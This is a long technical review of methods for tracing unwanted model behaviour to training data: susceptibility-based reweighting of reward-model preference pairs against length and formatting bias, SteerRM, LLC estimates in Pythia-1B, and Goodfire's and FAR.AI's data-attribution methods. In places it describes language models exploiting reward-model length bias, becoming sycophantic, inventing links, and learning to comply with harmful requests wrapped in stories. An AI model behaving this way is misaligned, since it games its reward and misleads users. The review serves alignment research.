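Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 when the chosen answer scores two points higher than the other, and rises to 2.13 when it scores two points lower. The developer later trains a language model to produce answers that score highly, so a systematic flaw in the scores shows up in its answers.

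In open preference datasets, the longer answer is preferred 56% to 63% of the time. A reward model can therefore lower its loss by scoring longer answers higher, and trained reward models favor length more strongly than this mild imbalance would suggest. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat in which one reward model gave a correct one-sentence explanation 4.48 points. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

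RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues' benchmark for measuring this bias, has 1,327 prompts about chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each prompt has a right and a wrong answer, each written in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. In chat, the concise answers average 40 tokens and the detailed ones average between 350 and 490. Pairing every style of right answer with every style of wrong answer gives nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three splits.

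- **Easy:** the right answer has the more elaborate style.
- **Normal:** both answers have the same style.
- **Hard:** the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

A reward model that rated responses by style alone would score 100% on Easy and zero on Hard, while one unaffected by style would score about the same on all three splits. The top model in Liu and colleagues' ranking scored 89.0% on Easy and 46.6% on Hard, below the 50% that random guessing would score on any split.

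### From a trained model to a weight for every pair

Wang and colleagues proceeded in five steps.

1. They trained a reward model, starting from Google's open language model Gemma 2 9B, on a public collection of preference pairs called Skywork-Reward-Preference. After they dropped pairs in which truncation had made both answers identical, 74,508 remained.
2. They sampled parameter settings around the result with SGLD, using four runs and saving 100 settings from each.
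3. They computed each training pair's susceptibility for each RM-Bench split from how the two losses varied together across these samples.
4. They chose a target for the benchmark losses and used the pseudo-inverse from the earlier patterning experiments to turn it into one weight per pair.
5. They started again from Gemma 2 9B and retrained, multiplying each pair's loss by its weight.

The main target was to change three observables, the losses on Easy, Normal and Hard, in the proportions (2, −1, −2). The target includes a higher loss on Easy because style cues make that split easy, so a model that stops using them has to do worse there.

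The weights averaged 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.56, and 5.3% of them were negative. For the pairs with negative weights, Wang and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers and used the weight's absolute value, so these pairs trained the new model to prefer the answer labeled as rejected. They call this a heuristic. If the model already scores the chosen answer three points higher, the swap makes the gradient about 20 times as large as it would be under the formula.

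As in the parentheses experiment, the changes were too large for the straight-line approximation. At the strength used in the experiment, the formula predicted that the Normal loss would fall by about 1. A model that gives both answers the same score has a loss of 0.69, and this model was right on 71% of Normal comparisons, so the predicted fall would probably have taken the loss below zero, which is impossible for this kind of loss.

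### Results over five seeds

Wang and colleagues retrained with five random seeds. They also tried a target with fifteen observables, one for each of the three splits on each of five kinds of prompt. The last column shows results on RewardBench 2, a benchmark whose prompts come from neither RM-Bench nor the training data.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
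|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three-observable target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen-observable target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three observables, accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 points, with a standard error of 1.2. Chance differences between training runs can't explain a change that large. However, the five retraining runs used different seeds but the same weights, from a single round of sampling, so the standard error doesn't include any error in the susceptibilities.

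The accuracy gap between the Easy and Hard splits shrank from 45.2 points to 17.0, while overall accuracy fell by 0.4 points. The retrained model makes about as many mistakes as before, but fewer of them favor the more elaborate answer. A model that ignored style and judged content as well as the original did would score about 70.6 on every split, less than four points above the original average, so an unchanged average is close to what one should expect. However, accuracy fell by 1.5 points on the Normal split, which is the best measure of how well a model judges content.

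Replacing a steady preference for length with scattered errors may still be worthwhile, because scattered errors are harder for a language model trained against the reward model to exploit. The language model can exploit a steady preference for length simply by writing more.

The average gap of 17.0 flatters the result, as the gaps for each kind of prompt show.

| Easy minus Hard, in points | Original weights | Three observables | Fifteen observables |
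|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 60.6 | −0.4 | 46.5 |
| Code | 43.9 | 43.8 | 39.7 |
| Mathematics | 67.3 | 42.1 | 27.4 |
| Safety, should refuse | 2.2 | −7.0 | 0.6 |
| Safety, should answer | 21.4 | −36.9 | 9.9 |

The three-observable target removed the gap in chat, left it unchanged in code, and reversed it in safety, so the negative safety gaps cancel part of the remaining gap in a signed average. The average absolute gap, with the two safety groups pooled as in the benchmark, fell from 45.2 to 26.0. The fifteen-observable target reached 29.4 on the same measure, so the two targets are closer than the headline figures suggest. In code, accuracy on Normal was 52% before and 53% after. The model can barely distinguish working code from broken code, so it has little besides style to base its scores on, and reweighting the same pairs did not change that.

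### Tracing the damage on harmless questions

The worst side effect was on questions that sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The right response is to answer rather than refuse. Accuracy on the Easy split of these questions fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the problem came from training pairs that teach a model to answer harmless questions. A helpful answer is usually much longer than a refusal, so these pairs look just like examples of length bias. They searched the training data for refusals, using phrases such as "I cannot help", and compared the weights.

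| Training pairs | Number | Mean weight |
|---|---|---|
| All | 74,508 | 0.97 |
| Chosen answer over twice as long, rejected answer not a refusal | 10,153 | 0.56 |
| Chosen answer over twice as long, only the rejected answer a refusal | 2,112 | 0.27 |

Length explains about 60% of the low weight in the last row, and the rest is specific to refusals. More than a quarter of those 2,112 pairs had negative weights, so retraining favored the refusal for those pairs. In one, the prompt asks for a story about two characters putting out a campfire. The chosen answer tells the story, and the rejected one declines to describe how to smother a fire.

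To test the explanation, they set the weights of these 2,112 pairs to 1 and retrained, again with five seeds. Easy accuracy on the harmless questions rose to 83.0%, reversing about 70% of the drop. The main result held, with overall Hard accuracy at 57.0% and RewardBench 2 still at 76.0%. The average of the three splits was 68.1%, higher than for both the original model and the uncorrected one. This hand-corrected version is arguably the best model in the study, although they chose the correction after seeing the failure on the same benchmark they used to judge it.

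The ablation confirms that these pairs caused most of the drop. It is weaker evidence that susceptibilities were needed to find them. The suspicion came from the benchmark's design, and the weights then showed how large the effect was and which pairs were responsible. Wang and colleagues report no control in which they reset an equal number of other pairs with long chosen answers, which would have shown how much the recovery depended on resetting these particular pairs.

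The fifteen-observable target avoided the problem without a manual correction. It specifies a higher Easy loss and a lower Hard loss for each kind of prompt, with Normal unchanged, and Easy accuracy on the harmless questions fell by only 1.7 points. However, the RewardBench 2 score fell by 4.3 points, and the method swapped the labels on 18.1% of the training pairs. The new weights raised the influence of OffsetBias, a subset designed to counter style bias, which is a good sign because nothing in the method identified it. They also lowered the influence of Magpie Ultra, 22,624 pairs that mostly contrast a sound answer with one full of stray markup. Those pairs improve RM-Bench results overall, but the formula gives them less weight because they help most on Easy. This may explain some of the loss on RewardBench 2, but nobody has tested it.

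A three-observable target, (4, −1, −2) at lower strength, raised Hard by 9.2 points, nearly as much as the fifteen-observable target did, and changed RewardBench 2 by only −0.2, well within the error. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the target. The researchers chose theirs by comparing the results of several training runs, and the mathematics provides no way to rank targets in advance.

### SteerRM, a method without retraining

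The closest published competitor is *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a method for reducing formatting bias in a finished reward model. It uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Sun and colleagues generated 500 pairs of answers with the same wording, one with Markdown and one without. They found the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the Markdown and set them to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer.

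Across six reward models built on Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on Hard rose by an average of 7.3 points and accuracy on Easy fell by an average of 5.1. The largest gain on Hard in this main experiment was 10.3 points. When Sun and colleagues used RM-Bench's own answers to pick the features, one model gained 13.2 points on Hard, lost 6.9 on Easy and gained 2.0 overall. Wang and colleagues compare their 14.2 points with this 13.2 because their method also used RM-Bench.

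The two figures come from different models with different starting points (42.4% on Hard for Gemma, 47.3% for the Llama-based model), and the one-point difference between them is smaller than the standard error of the patterning result. Sun and colleagues also report gains larger than 13.2 points, which they got by taking features found in one reward model and suppressing them in others. One of these models, URM, gained 14.2 points on Hard while its overall accuracy rose by 0.6. Another gained 28.4 points on Hard, but its accuracy on Easy dropped from 91.9% to 54.2% and its overall accuracy fell by 6.5 points. A large gain on Hard is therefore easy to get if accuracy elsewhere is allowed to fall, so it means little without the results on the other splits.

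On this evidence, patterning matches SteerRM without clearly beating it, and takes far more computation. But SteerRM requires an already trained sparse autoencoder for the underlying model, and the user must be able to write pairs that differ only in the unwanted property. Patterning needs a benchmark whose scores reveal the bias.

### The length-only comparison

Patterning does not seem to work mainly by lowering the weight of pairs with long chosen answers, so a word count probably could not replace the sampling. Length is the surface feature that best predicts the three-observable weights, but the correlation is only −0.23. Among pairs of similar length, the correlations with lists and headings nearly disappear. With fifteen observables, the correlation with length is also close to zero.

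Wang and colleagues tried a length-based reweighting once, without tuning it. Accuracy rose to 72.0% on Hard but fell to 46.3% on Easy. The RewardBench 2 score fell by 9.4 points, compared with 1.5 points for patterning in a comparable run.

Their length rule was far too strong to be a fair rival. Suppose a pair's chosen answer exceeds the rejected one by one standard deviation more than usual. The rule gives that pair a weight of about −1.5, which means swapping its label and counting it one and a half times. In patterning's own weights, the same difference in length goes with a change of only about 0.13, so the rule is some 19 times steeper. (It leaves pairs with more extreme length differences at their normal weight.)

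A milder length rule might do much better, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. If all its effects shrank in proportion, a rule tuned to match patterning's gain on Hard in that run would lower the RewardBench 2 score by about 3.8 points, still a larger drop than patterning's. But the effects may not shrink in proportion, especially once the rule stops swapping labels. Patterning's advantage over a word count remains unproven until someone tries several strengths of the length rule, which would take only a few training runs and no sampling.

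### Shared benchmark items

Wang and colleagues set the target using susceptibilities computed from the losses on all 1,327 RM-Bench prompts, then reported accuracy on those same prompts. They also used RM-Bench to choose among targets. They did not use RewardBench 2 to compute the susceptibilities, but they consulted it when choosing the target and the strength, so they call it a validation benchmark and do not claim that it was held out.

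This overlap is less serious than training on the test, because the reward model never trains on a benchmark answer. The benchmark influences each pair's weight only through three or fifteen averaged losses, which leaves little room to memorize particular items. The weights could still fit patterns specific to the benchmark, such as the way one language model, GPT-4o, lengthens and formats nearly all of the answers. Computing susceptibilities on half the prompts and testing on the other half would detect fitting to individual items, and testing on a benchmark with answers from other sources would detect fitting to these broader patterns.

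RM-Bench also varies only length and Markdown. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) found that a leading open reward model often favors answers with redundant spacing or made-up content. A target built from RM-Bench's splits does not include reducing either of these biases.

A deeper problem is that a reward model's accuracy on any fixed set of answers can't show whether a bias has gone or has moved to a related feature. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) proves this and demonstrates it by training a small language model against a reward model with a penalty for length. Answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither the confidence it expressed nor its accuracy.

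Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model to pick the best of several answers or to train a language model briefly, then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in the results. Wang and colleagues did neither. RM-Bench scores do seem to partly predict how well language models trained against a reward model perform. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55, although with few models the evidence was weak (p = 0.07). Wang and colleagues' experiment therefore shows that a reward model's choices between ready-made answers changed, but it is unknown whether a language model trained against it would write better answers.

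### Transfer to other models, and the cost

Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 data-center chips. Recording every pair's loss at each of the 400 saved settings requires about 400 passes through the data, compared with one for training. Every new target then needs a full retraining, which SteerRM does not require.

Reusing the weights would avoid computing them again for each model. Wang and colleagues retrained three other models with the weights they had computed on Gemma 2 9B, again with five seeds each. The first four columns of numbers are for the three-observable target.

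| Retrained model | Hard | Easy | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 | Hard, fifteen observables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +16.0 | −17.7 | −1.0 | −3.2 | +8.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B (source) | +14.2 | −14.0 | −0.4 | −1.4 | +10.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +13.6 | −16.0 | −1.2 | −2.2 | +6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.8 | −2.1 | +0.1 | −0.6 | +1.9 |

The weights work almost as well on other Gemma models as on the one they came from. This is the most useful result for a developer because it suggests that weights computed on a small model can be applied to a large one. The test covers an increase from 9 to 27 billion parameters. Computing the weights on the 2-billion-parameter model would have made a stronger test, and sampling would take much less compute there.

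On Llama, the gain on Hard is less than two standard errors from zero, whereas SteerRM gained 9.2 points on a reward model from the same Llama family. Wang and colleagues suggest that successful transfer means the weights reflect something about the data. The Llama result limits that interpretation, because Llama started with a similar bias and trained on the same pairs, so weights that simply marked biased examples should have helped there too. The weights seem to depend partly on how Gemma models learn, or on training settings such as the learning rate, which was five times higher for Llama than for Gemma 2 9B.

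### Benchmark losses in place of learning coefficients

The observables in the reward-model experiment are ordinary benchmark losses, averaged over the posterior near the trained model, whereas the parentheses experiment used the LLCs of two competing solutions. No step of the reward-model pipeline estimates a learning coefficient. The sampling also differs from the standard LLC recipe, which would set nβ to about 6,600 for this many pairs. Wang and colleagues used 300.

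Singular learning theory still contributes the sampler, which researchers developed for the LLC, and Elliott and Murfet's proof that the susceptibility estimates converge even for singular models such as neural networks. But the experiment can be understood without knowing about λ. The identity that turns a derivative into a covariance also holds for regular models, and Wang and colleagues note that their susceptibilities are closely related to influence functions, an older way to estimate how single training examples affect a model.

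The experiment therefore does not answer Alice's question about what to do when the LLC changes. It does answer a broader doubt about whether people working on singular learning theory could produce an intervention that works on a model of realistic size, since they produced one for a bias that is easy to measure. That bias is also one of the easier ones to remove. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that simple linear corrections work for length bias in current reward models but not for sycophancy.

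Researchers could test the LLC itself at this scale by repeating the parentheses experiment with two reward models that fit the training pairs equally well, one relying on style and the other on content.

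## Whether singular learning theory adds anything to cheaper methods

The reward-model experiment never used the learning coefficient, so it is unclear whether a developer who wants the same result needs singular learning theory or could use an older, simpler calculation. One group has compared LLC estimates with such a calculation in a billion-parameter language model. Two other groups have published faster ways to find the training data behind an unwanted behavior.

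### Pythia-1B and the bracket circuit

The Fisher information is the obvious alternative to the LLC. If an LLC estimate depends only on the Fisher matrix, a developer can compute the matrix and skip the sampling. Ethan Ji, Wei Wang and Yizhou Sun tested for this dependence in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*.

The researchers used Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers. Each layer has eight attention heads and one MLP, a block that processes every token separately, so the model has 144 components. The task was to close nested brackets of four types in the right order. A program can do this by keeping a stack of open brackets and always closing the one on top, so they knew exactly what a network has to track at each position.

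To find out which components do this work, they removed components' outputs and watched how the predictions changed, without using any geometry. This gave them a circuit of 26 components in five stages. As a check, they deleted the part of the circuit's internal signal that represents the stack. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, whereas deleting random parts of the same size left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. They could then test whether geometric measurements would identify the same components.

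### An estimate made almost entirely of curvature

If the loss around a component's trained parameters is an exact bowl, the LLC estimate has a closed form:

q = ½ · Σᵢ τr²μᵢ / (1 + τr²μᵢ)

Here μᵢ is the steepness of the bowl in direction i, an eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix. The inverse temperature τ corresponds to nβ, and r is how far the spring lets each parameter move (γ = 1/r²). A direction with τr²μ = 9 contributes ½ × 9/10 = 0.45, close to the maximum of one half. A direction ten times steeper contributes only slightly more, 0.495, and one with τr²μ = 0.1 contributes 0.045.

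When τr² is small, q is proportional to the Fisher trace, the sum of the steepnesses, and a few very steep directions can dominate it. When τr² is large, q approaches half the number of directions that the data constrain, however steep each one is. David MacKay derived the same soft count in 1992 as the effective number of well-determined parameters, without using any theory of singularities.

Real losses are not exactly quadratic, so Ji and colleagues also measured what the formula leaves out. In a region where the model's predictions barely change, the omitted fourth-order part made up a median of only 0.032% of the estimate at τr² = 10,000, across the components and checkpoints they sampled. Within that region, a developer who knows the Fisher matrix can therefore calculate nearly the whole estimate.

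The count q also kept rising as τ grew, although a learning coefficient is a limit and q should therefore level off. It rose about fourfold with each tenfold increase in τr² up to a million, and faster beyond that, because steepness varies continuously across directions, with no gap between constrained and free ones. Anyone who reports an LLC for a component of this model therefore has to state the scale at which it was measured.

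### When the model changes and which component changed

At the final checkpoint, ranking the 144 components by LLC estimate gave roughly the same order as ranking them by how much their removal changed the predictions (a rank correlation of 0.64). The Fisher trace would have worked just as well, since its ranking had a correlation of 0.997 with the LLC ranking. On brackets in natural text, the correlation between LLC estimate and removal effect fell to 0.16. Measuring distances in different parameter units, with a different overall scale, raised the correlations with removal effect from 0.64 to 0.86 and from 0.16 to 0.56, so a good part of the agreement depends on the choice of units and scale, which the theory doesn't determine.

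A developer who monitors training cares more about changes. For each component, the researchers calculated how a geometric measurement and the effect of removing the component changed between neighboring checkpoints. They compared the two sets of changes, controlling for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. They then repeated the comparison using the median effect across all components instead of the component's own effect.

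| Measurement | Correlation with the component's own effect | Correlation with the median effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions (τr² = 10⁶) | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Sensitivity to scaling the component's output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The Fisher trace helps identify when the model as a whole is changing, but hardly helps identify which part is. The count, which the LLC is meant to capture, does distinguish between components, and this is the clearest contribution of the LLC's perspective. But it works worst on the circuit's components, where a developer would most want it to work. The correlation was 0.09 for those 26 components and 0.47 for the others. The researchers' explanation is that a circuit component becomes more important by growing stronger along directions that the data already constrain, which raises the trace but doesn't change the count.

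The best measurement in the table does not come from singular learning theory. It records how fast the predictions change when a component's output is scaled slightly up or down, and it takes a handful of forward passes. Its correlation of 0.97 is unsurprising, because removing a component means scaling its output to zero. That also makes removal easy, so a developer who wants to know how much a component matters can remove it and measure the effect.

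Fisher calculations still take considerable compute. To estimate one component's trace, Ji and colleagues multiplied vectors by the Fisher matrix 64 times using all 128 strings, and each product takes more compute than an ordinary gradient. Their two sampling runs per component took less compute, with 320 steps on eight strings each. The advantage of the Fisher calculation is that its result does not depend on tuning a sampler.

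### Sampling too far or not at all

Timaeus's rule of thumb is that anyone who can train a model can also sample from its local posterior, but the standard sampler had trouble staying local in Pythia-1B.

With a step size η, SGLD's noise alone moves a parameter by about √(ηs) after s steps. At η = 0.00001, that is 0.04 after 160 steps, which is comparable to a typical weight in this model (a few hundredths). With standard settings from DevInterp, Timaeus's sampling software, the median run ended with its weights displaced by about three times their typical size. The researchers ran two chains in each of 24 conditions, covering several components, the full model and four checkpoints. All 48 chains left the region where predictions are preserved.

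The resulting estimates made no sense as volume exponents. The gradient term was more than 200 times weaker than the noise at each step, but it pushed consistently in one direction, so it fine-tuned the model on the small batch of bracket strings. This brought the average loss below its starting value, which made the estimate negative in at least 21 of the 24 conditions.

Smaller steps would only delay the problem, because at the standard spring strength of γ = 100, a parameter that the data do not constrain would eventually spread to a standard deviation of 0.1, several times the size of a typical weight. Keeping the samples close requires a strength of about 700,000, at which the loss has almost no influence on where the samples go, so they reproduce the prior and carry no information about the network. The researchers found no setting between those extremes that worked. They instead drew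 random displacements of a fixed size, discarded any that left the region, and weighted the rest by their loss.

These chains were short, and the loss covered only closing brackets in 128 strings. Researchers who sample on a broad mix of text, with far more data and carefully tuned steps, may do better. The experiment does not show that earlier estimates on Pythia models are wrong, only that stable, consistent numbers are not enough to establish that an estimate is sound. Anyone who reports an LLC for a large model should also report how far the samples moved and how much the predictions changed.

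Samples from too far away may still carry information. The bracket task requires a network to track how far back the last unmatched bracket is, and Pythia-1B learned to represent this distance during training. After controls, the sampler's estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the growth of that representation across checkpoints, while none of the local measurements followed it. The correlation nearly vanished for changes between neighboring checkpoints, so the estimates could not have shown when the ability appeared. In the reward-model experiment, Wang and colleagues needed only covariances that identified the right training pairs, which may not require a faithful LLC estimate.

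### Vaintrob's objection

Dmitry Vaintrob would expect a count that never settles. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he accepts Watanabe's theorems but doubts that real networks come close to meeting their conditions. The theorems apply to a fixed network as the amount of data grows without limit. Real networks have very many parameters, and in the worst case the amount of data needed to guarantee the predictions could be exponential in some power of the parameter count.

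He adds that an exact singularity is fragile. If the loss rises as v⁴ in some direction, that direction contributes 1/4 to λ. Adding a small quadratic term, so that K = v⁴ + 0.0001v², changes the exact contribution to 1/2, because the quadratic term dominates close enough to the minimum. But it dominates only where |v| is below 0.01, and the posterior needs around 100 million examples to concentrate there. With a million examples, the direction still behaves almost as though it contributed 1/4.

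In this example, applying the theorem to the true loss gives the wrong number for any realistic dataset. Treating the small term as zero gives the right one, because 0.0001 is so far below 1. Vaintrob argues that real networks lack such clean gaps. His main example is approximating a weight matrix by a product of two thinner ones, which developers do to fine-tune a model with less compute. A matrix has a list of strengths, its singular values, and the theory makes a useful prediction if some are exactly zero and the rest are well above it. In trained networks, the i-th strength falls off roughly as i^(−α), with α between 0.3 and 0.5. At α = 0.4, the 101st strength is only 0.4% smaller than the 100th, so there is no natural cutoff below which to treat strengths as zero. According to Vaintrob, every choice of cutoff gives a free energy that grows with the data at the wrong rate. He says that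 he has left out much of the mathematics, so this claim still needs to be checked.

His other example is modular addition, the standard task for studying grokking. Mean-field theory, a different theory from physics, treats each hidden unit as a random draw from one distribution, and Vaintrob reports that experiments on this task confirm its predictions. The main term of the free energy is then a fixed amount per hidden unit. That amount comes from a numerical integral and isn't a rational number, whereas learning coefficients always are.

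Vaintrob admires much of the experimental work but wants to rename it. Susceptibilities, free energies and the LLC estimate (which he calls a heat capacity) are thermodynamic quantities. They are meaningful for any system with a posterior, whether or not singularities dominate its behavior, just as the simulated magnet had susceptibilities. On his view, the experiments support a thermodynamic approach to learning but provide little evidence about singularities.

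The objection weakens forecasts that use the term λ log n. For example, the calculation in which an aligned solution overtakes a misaligned one at 43,000 examples assumes that each solution has a fixed coefficient, but in Pythia-1B the count depended on the scale. The objection doesn't affect patterning, which relies on an identity between a derivative and a covariance that holds for any posterior.

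The best reply is that LLC estimates can still be useful for comparing solutions, even if they don't describe the limit of infinite data. A developer choosing between two datasets needs to know which solution is simpler at the scale of her own data, and an estimate made at that scale can be right about this even if it would change with a thousand times more examples. The parentheses experiment is consistent with this view, since the LLCs got the direction of the shift right but not the odds. Vaintrob himself compares singular learning theory to the harmonic oscillator, an idealized spring that gives physicists good intuition about systems it does not describe exactly. That comparison supports using the theory to guide research, but it is weaker support for using any number from the theory in a release decision.

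### Goodfire: comparing the answers before training

If patterning doesn't depend on singularities, it has to be judged against every other method for tracing behavior to data. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, from the interpretability company Goodfire, that works before training starts. The paper applies it to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

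The method needs a sparse autoencoder for the model. Bhalla and colleagues run the autoencoder on the chosen and rejected answers. They group features that tend to fire together, and they group answer pairs that cover similar topics. For each combination of feature group and topic group, they check whether the features fire more often in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones, compared with the rest of the dataset.

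Suppose 1,000 pairs involve crime fiction. A refusal feature fires only in the chosen answer in 50 of them and only in the rejected answer in 350, for an average of −0.30. If the average elsewhere is +0.05, the score is −0.30 − 0.05 = −0.35, so the method predicts that training will make the model refuse less often in this context. Subtracting the average elsewhere matters because chosen answers tend to be longer, which makes many features more likely to fire in them.

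Bhalla and colleagues tested the predictions by training Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs. They sampled the model's answers before and after training and compared the predicted changes in feature groups with the actual ones. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variance (R² = 0.9). A finer version, which predicts how the model's answers change for particular kinds of prompt, had an R² of 0.58. Many of those kinds each make up only about 0.1% of the data.

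An R² of 0.9 looks stronger than any result in the patterning papers, but it comes from an easier task. DPO rewards a model for whatever separates chosen from rejected answers, so we would expect the most common differences to show up after training. The test prompts also came from Dolci, and the same autoencoder produced both the predictions and the measurements, so both would miss any behavior that the autoencoder has no feature for.

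Goodfire is building the method into a product, and its post *Predictive Data Debugging* describes several findings that few people would have thought to test for. Training pairs that wrap a harmful request in a story taught the model to comply. Sycophancy stayed about level overall but rose for grand-sounding nonsense about physics. After training, the model gave many more links on sensitive topics, and nearly all of those inspected were invented. These findings weaken the case for the LLC as an unsupervised signal, because a different unsupervised method found unwanted behaviors, labeled them and identified the responsible data, none of which an LLC curve can do.

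Fixing them was harder. Developers can remove the data responsible, subtract a feature's score from the reward, steer the model's internal activity during training, or add a prompt that asks for the unwanted trait so that the model doesn't learn it as a general habit. In a test with planted traits, Bhalla and colleagues rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts so that they mentioned goblins, and the model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers. All four kinds of fix sharply reduced this. For excess formatting, the problem closest to the reward-model experiment, removing individual tokens and adjusting the reward worked best and mostly preserved accuracy. But Goodfire reports that its fixes only partly reduced the invented links and the flattery about physics.

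### FAR.AI: influence on a concept

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, start from influence functions. Like a susceptibility, an influence function estimates how an observable φ changes when one training example gets slightly more weight:

influence = −gᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

Here g is the gradient of φ, g_z is the gradient of the loss on the example, and H is the Hessian of the training loss. If the posterior around the network is Gaussian, its covariance matrix is (nβH)⁻¹, and the covariance between φ and the example's loss is approximately gᵀH⁻¹g_z/(nβ). A susceptibility is minus that covariance, so it is approximately the influence divided by nβ. In a regular model with enough data, the two methods therefore rank training examples identically.

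Influence estimates based on the Hessian and those based on sampling can differ in a singular model. In a direction where the loss rises as v⁴, the Hessian is zero and has no inverse. Users of influence functions typically add a small constant to the Hessian, and in such a direction that constant alone determines the answer. A sampler that works properly measures how far the loss stays low in that direction, which is the advantage of sampling that singular learning theory predicts.

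FAR.AI's contribution is to change φ. An influence function usually measures how much each training example affected one particular answer, and it tends to return examples that share words with that answer. Kowal and colleagues instead measure each example's effect on the strength of a concept inside the model, such as a direction in its internal activity that corresponds to "evil" answers. They also derive faster approximations by replacing the matrices that take the most compute with the identity and simplifying what remains. The crudest, Vector Filter, measures only how strongly each training example activates the concept.

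On 1,000 examples, Vector Filter took 57 seconds and the full method took 1,170 seconds, about as long as ordinary influence functions. If the time grows in proportion, 74,508 examples (the number of pairs in the reward-model experiment) would take a little over an hour with Vector Filter and about a day with the full method. Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 chip-hours. The comparison is rough because the models, hardware and text lengths differ, but the gap is so wide that a good deal of error wouldn't close it.

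To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, on datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half contained harmful material such as bad medical advice or insecure code. They removed the highest-ranked examples, retrained, and had another model score how evil the answers were. The full method worked best on all four datasets, and the shortcuts often matched ordinary influence functions. On a real dataset of conversations, Kowal and colleagues used Vector Filter to pick the safest 5%. A model trained on that 5% followed instructions as well as one trained on everything, and its evil score was substantially lower. When the training data differ greatly from the situations in which the developer tests the model, the shortcuts do worse and the full method is more reliable.

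### The missing comparison

The methods ask for different things from the person using them.

| | Patterning | Bhalla and colleagues | Kowal and colleagues, full method | Vector Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user supplies | A benchmark whose losses reveal the problem | A sparse autoencoder | A direction for the concept and some test inputs | A direction for the concept |
| Training on the data first | Yes | No | Yes | No |
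| Work on the training data | About 400 forward passes | One forward pass | A gradient for each example and an approximate inverse Hessian | One forward pass |
| Output | A weight for every example | Concepts likely to rise or fall, with the data responsible | A ranking of examples | A ranking of examples |
| Main result | 14.2 points more accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard split | R² of 0.9 for predicted changes | Lower evil scores after filtering | Full instruction-following from 5% of the data |

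No known experiment directly compares patterning with either group's method, and the published results aren't comparable because they measure different things in different models. Such an experiment would not be difficult. Three teams could start from the preference pairs that Wang and colleagues used. One would choose weights using susceptibilities, another using autoencoder features for length and formatting, and the third using influence functions on the same benchmark losses. Each would retrain the same model and report accuracy on the Hard split at an equal loss elsewhere. Influence functions are the most interesting alternative because they are meant to estimate exactly the same derivative. If they did as well, a developer would have no reason to do the sampling that susceptibilities require.

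Unlike the rankings, patterning combines several goals in a single calculation, such as lowering one loss while holding another steady, and the fifteen-observable target showed that this can prevent side effects. But the inversion works on any table of derivatives, so a developer could fill the table with influence functions and apply the same pseudo-inverse. Mathematically, nothing would be lost in a regular model.

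### The case for having a theory

The remaining argument for singular learning theory is that a theory specifies what to measure and when a method should fail. Without a theory, a method found by trial and error may work on five datasets and then fail unexpectedly on the sixth.

Ji and colleagues give an example of the kind of failure the theory can predict. A network's output is a + b − ab, and both parameters are trained to 1, so the output is 1. Setting either parameter to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero drops it to 0, so each part backs up the other. If u and v are the distances of a and b from 1, the squared error is u²v². The Fisher matrix is zero, and varying or removing either part alone has no effect, so the methods that need less compute all score both parts as unimportant. The learning coefficient of the pair is 1/2 rather than 0, which correctly indicates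 a constraint.

Pythia-1B's eight first-layer heads also form a redundant group, and removing all of them does far more damage than the summed damage from removing each one alone. Changes in the heads' summed Fisher traces correlated with changes in the summed effects of single removals (0.71), but not with changes in the effect of removing the whole group (0.03). A developer who relied on measurements of single components to remove a dangerous ability could miss other components that back it up.

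The LLC does not solve this problem, because she would have to estimate it for the right group, and a model with 144 components has 10,296 pairs and far more groups of eight. Once she suspects a group, she can test it by removing all of it. The researchers also tried measuring how pairs of components interact beyond what the Fisher matrix captures. The correlation between this measure and the actual interaction was about 0.15 for pairs in the circuit and 0.05 for other pairs, which is too weak to guide a search.

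The theory's warnings about patterning also have a mixed record. The parentheses and reward-model experiments both broke the small-change condition, but one coefficient moved the wrong way in the first, while the second still worked. The warning therefore gives a developer little help in deciding whether to retrain. Singular learning theory is also not the only source of such warnings. Kowal and colleagues' derivation shows which terms their shortcuts drop, so a user can see where the approximations enter.

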